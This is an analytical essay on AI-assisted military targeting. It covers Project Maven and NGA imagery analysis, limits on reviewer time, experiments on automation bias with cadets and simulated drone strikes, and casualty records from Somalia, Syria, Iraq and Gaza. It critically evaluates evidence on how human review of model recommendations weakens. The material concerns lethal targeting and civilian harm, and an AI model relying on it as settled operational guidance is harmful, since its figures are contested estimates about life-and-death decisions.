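Staffs would not necessarily do better without the software, because often nobody would look at the images that a vision model now checks. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Bredenkamp (2026), who now directs the NGA, expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's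 Whitworth Says*, analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. The extra images may show a rocket launcher or families queuing outside a building on the target list, but they can help protect those families only if someone has trained the models, or told the analysts, to look for them.

Shared records can also prevent errors caused by outdated copies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe US air planners who build their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different headquarters. Suppose a clinic moves into a workshop on Tuesday and staff put the building on the no-strike list. A planner still using Monday's spreadsheet may send an aircraft to strike it. A shared live record would prevent this if someone had entered the move. It would not have protected the school at Minab in Iran if Central Command's preliminary assessment is right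 that US maps had never recorded the site's change to civilian use.

Short development cycles can also help. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that the developers quickly improved it. They could notice because the mistakes were visible in the images, which would not be true of a wrong belief about who uses a building.

It is less certain how staffs will use the time they save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe, in a discussion of ammunition supply, that staff can either act sooner or review their plans more carefully. Commanders face the same choice in targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see how quickly the software handles information may underestimate the people and time that judgement still needs. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about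 which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Minutes for each nomination

Even at a slower pace, reviewers have little time for each nomination. A hypothetical staff of 20, each working one 12-hour shift a day without a break, would have 14.4 minutes per nomination at 1,000 nominations a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. If an intelligence officer and a lawyer both had to review each of the 5,000, they would have about a minute and a half apiece. The commander would need 100 reviewers to allow 14.4 minutes per nomination at that volume.

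A reviewer with 14 minutes could open the pictures of the workshop, read the translated call and perhaps ask whether anyone has considered that the site might be a repair yard. With under three minutes, the reviewer can probably only read a summary and look at one image.

A sensible staff would spend more time on the harder cases. It might spend one minute on each of the 5,000, discard 4,000 of them, and have 9.4 minutes for each of the rest. This could work well for military equipment, since a radar on a bare hilltop needs little more than a glance. But the staff needs a way to identify the easy cases, and the obvious choice is the model's confidence. The US Air Force's experimental model was overconfident, so this method would have treated its mistakes as easy cases.

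The real number of reviewers is secret, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. At the war's average of 340 targets a day, the hypothetical staff would have 42 minutes for each target struck, minus any time they spent on targets they rejected. Many of the sites hit on the first day had probably been in files for years. Reviewers are most likely to run short of time later, when the prepared files are used up and commanders still want targets.

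### Checking a case instead of building one

Even with enough time, checking a proposed target is different work from developing one. In the older routine, an analyst who wrote that a workshop was probably a drone store had first considered whether it repaired farm machinery, and had seen the evidence for and against as she collected it. A reviewer on a platform like Maven starts with a marked building and the records that led a person or the software to mark it. The reviewer can correctly confirm that the picture shows lorries and that the call is accurately translated, yet still approve a repair yard as a target because the records don't include the fact that it is harvest season.

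Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. She also says the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

This is one man's experience, and his trust may have grown because the detections kept turning out to be right, in which case quick acceptance was reasonable. He was also agreeing only that a shape was a launcher, which is a much smaller step than agreeing that someone should attack it, and later checks may follow. But he could not have known from clicking how many of the accepted detections were wrong, because he would have accepted a convincing false detection in the same way as a true one.

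CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people validate the labels and the platform makes this quick and easy. That shows that a check exists, but not that rigour has survived. Testing this would require putting known errors into the stream and counting how many the reviewers caught at 1,000 nominations a day and at 5,000. No such test of Maven is public. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more worried that people may be tempted to skip their own checks because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

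### What gets lost between systems

A reviewer can cross-check a claim only if its provenance is still attached. Suppose a vision model marks three vehicles outside the workshop, with 62% confidence, in a satellite image taken at two o'clock on Monday morning. Another program imports the position and the word "vehicles" but not the confidence or the time. A commercial firm analyses the same image and sends a report of "increased night activity". On Thursday an officer asks a language model about the workshop and gets the answer that two sources indicate regular night deliveries. Both sources rely on the same three-day-old image, and one of them is an uncertain detection, but to the officer the answer looks like current, corroborated intelligence.

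There is no public information on how often this happens with Maven. A single platform should lose fewer details than eight or nine separate systems did, since nobody has to retype anything. The danger is greater where Maven exchanges data with other software. Markham says the NGA's programme incorporates more than 40 tools belonging to the services and combatant commands.

Buying analysis from companies makes the problem worse, because readers who see a company's name on a report may not realize that a model wrote it. An NGA official said in 2026 that 85 to 90% of the contracts awarded under Luno, the agency's program for buying commercial analysis, use some form of AI (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*). These contracts cover unclassified work such as economic monitoring, so few may relate directly to targets.

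Mapmaking may also become automated. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) describes the agency's search for software that extracts buildings and roads from images and existing maps. If the software copied a building from a ten-year-old map and recorded only the date of extraction, the information would appear current.

The NGA has adopted one partial remedy. Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense in June that the agency had begun putting a standard border around AI-made products, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said that no human took part in producing or distributing them, and that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this.

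The label usefully shows a commander that no analyst has checked the product, but it omits the age of the image and the model's error rate under similar conditions. A border around a page is also easily lost when somebody copies coordinates from it into a target folder. Weeks earlier, Whitworth had acknowledged that the models' findings needed some corroboration before anyone briefed a combatant commander or the president. If a product reaches the commander's staff without going through an analyst, the staff have to corroborate it themselves, and they may have the least time to do it.

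### When results come back as labels

The NGA wants to use AI at every stage of the intelligence cycle. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) quotes Bredenkamp on a plan for "becoming an AI first organization". In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior official at the agency, described a part of the plan that he called a "virtuous data cycle", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. An analyst opens an image that computer vision has already processed and adds a judgement about what it means, and the agency feeds that judgement back into its AI systems.

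An analyst's corrections to the model are useful, but the analyst makes them after seeing the model's answer. If a tired reviewer clicks "accept" on 50 boxes and six are wrong, a system that trains on accepted boxes gains 50 examples, six of which train it to repeat its own mistakes. A later test against those labels would count the repeated mistakes as correct.

Strike assessments could have the same effect. Maven can store them, and Klare reports that it can review damage reports and produce new target lists from them within minutes. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon also trains models on these reports, but it would be an obvious step because labelled examples are scarce. Suppose that aircraft hit 100 buildings that a model had identified as drone stores, and that 72 of them really were. From above, all 100 look like rubble, and the staff record each one as "drone store, destroyed". If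 developers then use these records to measure the model's precision, it appears to be 100% instead of 72%. If they use the records to retrain the model, the training data will include 28 repair yards, warehouses and homes labelled as drone stores.

The agency could guard against the first problem with fairly little effort by having some analysts label a sample of images before they see the model's boxes, then comparing the results. Damage reports are harder to correct because, unless someone inspects the site or learns from a separate source what was inside, the only accurate label for a destroyed building is "unknown", which is of little use for training a model.

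## How people use target recommendations in experiments and surveys

Experimenters know the right answer to every case they show, so they can count how many wrong detections people accept. Outsiders cannot do this for officers using a platform like Maven. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on a military identification task and recorded what they did with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst.

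### Cadets and aircraft

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds, with feedback on each answer, and then ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, but in the harder ones the picture hid one of the three features.

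In most rounds, cadets gave an answer, then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

The comparison group had taken the same test in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This group came from several countries and does not represent the US public.

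| Measure | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
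| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures in the last row account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, although the cadets' 3.9% comes from only 20 instances. The paper's summary statistics show higher overall rates of changing answers (14% for cadets and 23% for the public) than its main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both.

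The reason the cadets differed is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The remaining possible explanations are military training, West Point's selective admissions, the bonus points cadets earned for taking part, and the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on technology. That is a fair point about recognising aircraft, but chatbots became widely known during those years, which may have changed people's willingness to believe an algorithm.

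The study also describes the cadets as better calibrated because they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the claims about it are true. In the experiment, though, the "extensively" tested adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were responding to a statement about reliability rather than a difference in accuracy. An officer who hears that a system has "proven itself" is in much the same position.

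### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error to automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that one had good reason to accept. Either error can lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

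Automation bias can also cause inaction. If software misses a rocket launcher, an analyst who relies on its alerts may never look at the image. The aircraft experiment could not measure this, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show automation bias. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and each accepts 90. One rejects the ten wrong ones, while the other rejects ten right ones and accepts all ten mistakes. Only someone who knows which recommendations were right can tell the two reviewers apart. Accepting everything can also be reasonable. A reviewer who would be right 70% of the time on her own does better by always following a model that is right 90% of the time, unless she can tell which cases it gets wrong. To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to show that the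 reviewer accepted advice despite having information that should have led her to doubt it.

The cadet study also seems to have miscounted rejections. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. But the cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The 229 rejections reported in the paper would be nearly nine in ten of those 258 rounds. The count appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept it. If the cadets were right as often as they were during practice, such cases would account for roughly 200 of the 229. The study therefore provides little evidence about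 algorithm aversion.

The figures for wrong advice seem to have a similar problem, since they include rounds in which people were already wrong and so had no right answer to give up. If the practice scores are a rough guide, about 11% of the cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 35% of the public. This would make the cadets' advantage larger than the paper reports.

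### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by their exposure to the subject, their experience with programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the least background would change their answers after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

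The data support the rise better than the fall. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people got full marks on both quiz questions, so the 16% comes from the end of a fitted curve, where there were few people.

Because half the advice was right, people who changed their answers less often may have avoided errors or missed corrections. The paper's appendix shows that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Knowledge of AI probably helped these people choose which advice to take.

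The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which would put them beyond the peak of the curve, where reliance falls. That fits their lower rate of switching. The 2026 analysis found no link between AI background and following wrong advice, but it tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve. Together, the two studies make it plausible that education about AI helps, but they don't show how much it helps or what kind of education is needed.

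People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This is roughly what one would hope for, since people who struggled had more to gain from help. But the public as a whole was right in only 53% of practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse on average by taking random advice.

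### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more switching in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants they were in a drone warfare simulation and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

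In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants changed their answers in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their answers in 67.3% of those rounds, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. People changed their answers 65.1% of the time when a machine's verdicts appeared in a text box, compared with 67.9% when a humanoid on screen spoke them. A plain label on a targeting display might therefore be enough to persuade people.

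However, participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" judgement than an "enemy" one, and they tended to keep answers they felt surer of. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among people who kept their answer and 49 among those who changed it. For someone that unsure, switching is sensible if the robot is even slightly more accurate than chance. The participants' mistake was to assume that it was, although they had been told it could be wrong and had seen no evidence of its accuracy. Those in the second experiment still rated it well above themselves at the task.

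It is less clear how well people chose which answers to give up. If they were as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in other rounds, the averages from the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. That is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one.

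An earlier experiment was closer to the task of picking a person from a list. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants looked at scanning results and named the person they thought was a terrorist. Almost nobody chose person C unaided. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, 35% chose him, and some said that AI does not make mistakes. Public opinion of AI may have changed a lot since then.

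Advice can also change people's judgements on questions that have no factual answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48% changed their choice, with nearly the same rate for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

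No group in that study answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from being asked again. The result is still relevant to targeting, because a commander who weighs civilian deaths against military gain is also making a moral judgement. The human adviser had a similar effect, which suggests that some apparent deference to machines is ordinary deference to a colleague.

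### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to show users why the software made a recommendation. For a suspected drone store, the display might list the lorry traffic at night and the phones that raised its score. The largest body of evidence on this comes from civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

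Neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how people and software divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems in their data, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also the usual arrangement in targeting.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss was 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 in tasks where people chose from fixed options. Individual results varied enormously, and much depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI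 was better.

In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

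If this holds in targeting, it favours having analysts check vehicle detections, at least where they recognise vehicles better than the software does. An officer who has little beyond a score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group is closer to the people reading hotel reviews. But the finding does not justify removing that officer from the process, because it compares average performance on a task, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. Giving the officer evidence that the model lacks would be better than removing them.

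A later reanalysis suggests that the effect of explanations may depend on whether people also get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, checking whether participants had learned the outcomes of their decisions. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the human and the AI alone. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse. This is plausible because people who never see outcomes can learn which explanations sound convincing, but not which ones accompany mistakes. However, the pattern comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Experiments that vary feedback directly would test whether it causes the difference.

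Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In medicine, a 2026 paper, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

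By contrast, the same paper reports that clinical professionals interviewed by Hassan and colleagues considered explanations essential for trust. They may be right that they need an explanation to overrule a machine with confidence, but an explanation can also make them trust a wrong recommendation more.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys of military personnel mostly measure opinions of this kind. Paul Lushenko, the researcher most associated with these surveys, surveyed US cadets with Robert Sparrow in 2024 and published a conjoint experiment on trust in AI within the US military in 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative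 understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

Respondents' agreement that humans should oversee AI is reassuring about the rules such people would favour. It is weaker evidence of what they would do late in a shift with 300 nominations waiting, because agreeing in a survey takes no effort.

The cadet study measured both attitudes and behaviour. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the young public agreement led by 27 points. The cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, and they followed wrong advice less often, so as a group their behaviour matched their stated caution. But they were more positive than the public about AI's benefits, and the two groups' overall trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59.

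A person's trust score also did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice. In the larger nine-country survey, people with above-average trust responded more to the claim that an algorithm was well tested, so attitudes matter to some extent. But measuring trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do, and an armed force that screened reviewers with a trust questionnaire might learn very little about who would catch a mistake.

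### From short tasks to targeting staffs

The differences between these experiments and targeting matter more than the similarities. In the easier aircraft rounds, the correct answer was visible, much as it is to an analyst who checks a marked vehicle against a clear image. An officer who checks a name on a list of suspected militants by listening for a male voice cannot see the correct answer, so applying the cadets' 8.3% to that task would make the officer look far too reliable.

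The experiments also differ from targeting platforms in the order of the steps. Both Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and Holbrook and colleagues' made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Holbrook and colleagues list deliberation before the advice appears as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. On a targeting platform the recommendation usually comes first, and the reviewer may never form an independent view. The experiments could therefore understate over-reliance, although this is a guess until someone tests both orders on the same military task.

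Other differences could make the problem look worse in the experiments than it would be in practice. The experiments' advice was wrong half the time, whereas a useful targeting model would be wrong less often, so habitually accepting its advice would do less damage per recommendation. Most participants were also amateurs with nothing at stake. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real military procedures and that researchers should test people with relevant expertise. More generally, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found that most of this research uses simulated AI and questioned whether the results carry over to deployed systems.

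Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Experiments of ten or twelve rounds are too short to reproduce months of work with a system that is usually right.

Feedback is probably the most important difference between these experiments and real targeting. In the usual experiment on trust in machines, participants learn the true answer after each decision and come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024). *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teams, adds that trust falls quickly after failures and recovers slowly. Targeting staffs seldom learn of their failures, so neither effect does much to keep them from trusting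 an inaccurate model.

The drone-strike experiments are closer to real targeting in this respect, because participants never learned whether they had been right. They kept following an adviser that was no better than chance. The finding most likely to apply to real targeting is that people who are unsure defer to a machine of unknown reliability, since targeting staffs often have the same uncertainty and even less chance to resolve it. The percentages are less likely to apply because they are specific to the experimental tasks.

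None of the experiments covers an organisation that tells its staff not to check recommendations. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers rather than operator bias. They doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza, and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little, because the procedure did not require scepticism.

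An armed force could learn much more by mixing old cases with known answers, such as sites its troops later searched, into its reviewers' work. Nobody has published a test of this kind for Maven. Some reviewers would record a judgement before seeing the model's output, and others would see the output first. The staff could then count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances and tell each reviewer the results, which would supply some of the missing feedback.

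## What casualty records show about AI-assisted targeting

Casualty records come from real attacks, so they avoid the artificiality of experiments. If a targeting model performs badly, civilian deaths should rise. In principle, someone could look for those additional deaths in the records, but connecting them to the model is difficult.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to assess AI-assisted targeting from casualty records. It compares US strikes in Somalia, mostly against the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab, before and after the Pentagon introduced Maven there. The Intercept published the investigation in November with Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm. The version on Airwars' site, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), follows Manson's book in placing Maven's introduction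 at Baledogle air base in December 2017.

The figures below, except those in the last row, come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the full article. Dividing those figures gives the last row.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
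| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, which is narrower than the headline suggests. He does not claim that Maven caused the rise, and the article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which could easily be due to chance. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 later strikes (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had been the same in both periods, a gap at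 least this wide would still occur about one time in four.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Donald Bolduc, who ran US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept in 2019 that the burden of proof about who could be targeted "changed dramatically", and that US forces then carried out strikes they previously would not have. The number of strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018.

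The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017 with the following two years, all under the looser rules, although eight months may contain too few harmful strikes for a clear answer. Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, so neither country can serve as a control for the other.

Dividing deaths by strikes adjusts for the rising strike count, but it could hide Maven's main effect because the software is meant to find more targets faster. If Maven made some of the extra strikes possible, it contributed to the deaths in them, even if it never mistook a civilian for a fighter. But if the new rules alone produced the extra strikes, Maven did not contribute to those deaths. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

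Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures are weak evidence about the models' accuracy in Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

### Counting the dead in Somalia

Airwars builds its Somali records from local and foreign news, military statements, human rights reports and social media. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) identified 329 likely US airstrikes in these records, and US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of them. The evidence for the other quarter comes from sources other than AFRICOM. For instance, Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* database includes an alleged drone strike in October 2018 that wounded three to five civilians. The entry relies on a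 single source, and there are competing claims about who was responsible.

Attribution is especially doubtful in the "before" period. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported". Airwars lists 64 alleged US strikes over a slightly longer period. The two counts may use different definitions, but another country's aircraft may have carried out some of the 64 strikes.

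General Stephen Townsend, who later led AFRICOM, dismissed Airwars' assertions about Iraq and Syria in 2017 as "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current. AFRICOM's own figures are harder to believe than those assertions. In 2019 it accepted that its strikes had killed two civilians in Somalia in ten years. The Intercept (2020) found that, for the first half of 2019, AFRICOM staff had logged seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, and that the United States acknowledged none. By mid-2026, AFRICOM had confirmed six civilian deaths, while Airwars listed 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 killed, according to Guardian reporting cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* (2026).

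AFRICOM's strike of 2 August 2018 shows how the official count of civilian casualties stays so low. AFRICOM announced that the strike had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians. Its internal assessment, which The Intercept obtained, described only two of the four men as armed and linked only three to al-Shabaab, based on unspecified "circumstantial factors". Amnesty International interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the dead were civilians: a businessman and two well-diggers. A developer who used AFRICOM's announcement to test a model would count all four men as correct identifications.

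Anyone repeating the comparison today would have even less official data. AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### The van at Barisha

Individual cases can show more than casualty totals if someone discloses what the software did. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

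Three men were in the van. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat says they were labourers driving home from an olive press and knew nothing of the raid.

The US military said the van had shown hostile intent. NPR, the US public radio network, sued for the Pentagon's confidential report and published its findings in 2023. According to the report, the van turned onto a road towards the compound, with US troops about 344 metres ahead, and kept going after an aircraft fired warning shots. The shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

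A pilot took explosions after the strike as a sign of weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) noted that the military had found no weapons. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as enemy fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

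Central Command rejected the claim of civilian casualties as "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. NPR (2024) reported that the Pentagon had since acknowledged a formal investigation. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results. On the public evidence, Barakat's account is more convincing. An advocacy group holds receipts showing that he had taken olives to a press in the days before, while the case against the men rests on a few seconds of driving.

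Even if his account is right in every detail, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of object recognition would count that as a success. People then inferred from the vehicle's direction and its failure to stop that the men inside were hostile. But the troops might not have fired on the van if the software had not drawn attention to it, although they might also have noticed it themselves as it drove towards them.

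### When nobody records the software's part

Militaries rarely disclose whether AI helped to identify the target of a particular strike, and officials may be unable to do so. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with the Independent, traced one death from those strikes. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was standing metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

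A Central Command spokesperson first told the reporters that there was no indication of AI at any point in targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars had by then reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments, and none had examined the technology used to choose the target.

Even with better logs, investigators would have trouble attributing an error to a particular part of the system. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting software as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If a vision model marks a car, a second program links the car to a phone, and a third ranks it for attack, an investigator has to know what each one contributed. Al-Rawi's death might not have resulted from a wrong identification, since the car may have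 been the right target.

### The Israeli database of dead fighters

*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified database that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate maintains. The database names 47,653 people whom the directorate considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and records which of them the army has killed. Sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents.

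By May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted about 53,000 deaths. The reporters subtracted the 8,900 from that total and inferred that over 83% of the dead were civilians, or over 86% if only the certain deaths are subtracted.

The "at least" in the headline is too strong, because the database omits fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If 5,000 such people were killed, the civilian share would be 74%. But the Health Ministry has probably missed deaths too, and if it also missed 20,000 civilians, the share would rise to 81%. Israel's outgoing chief of staff claimed in January 2025 that 20,000 militants had been killed, which would still imply a civilian share of 62%.

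There are good reasons to prefer the database to such claims. A security source said the army's earlier totals relied largely on officers' testimony, whereas the database requires evidence for each name. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

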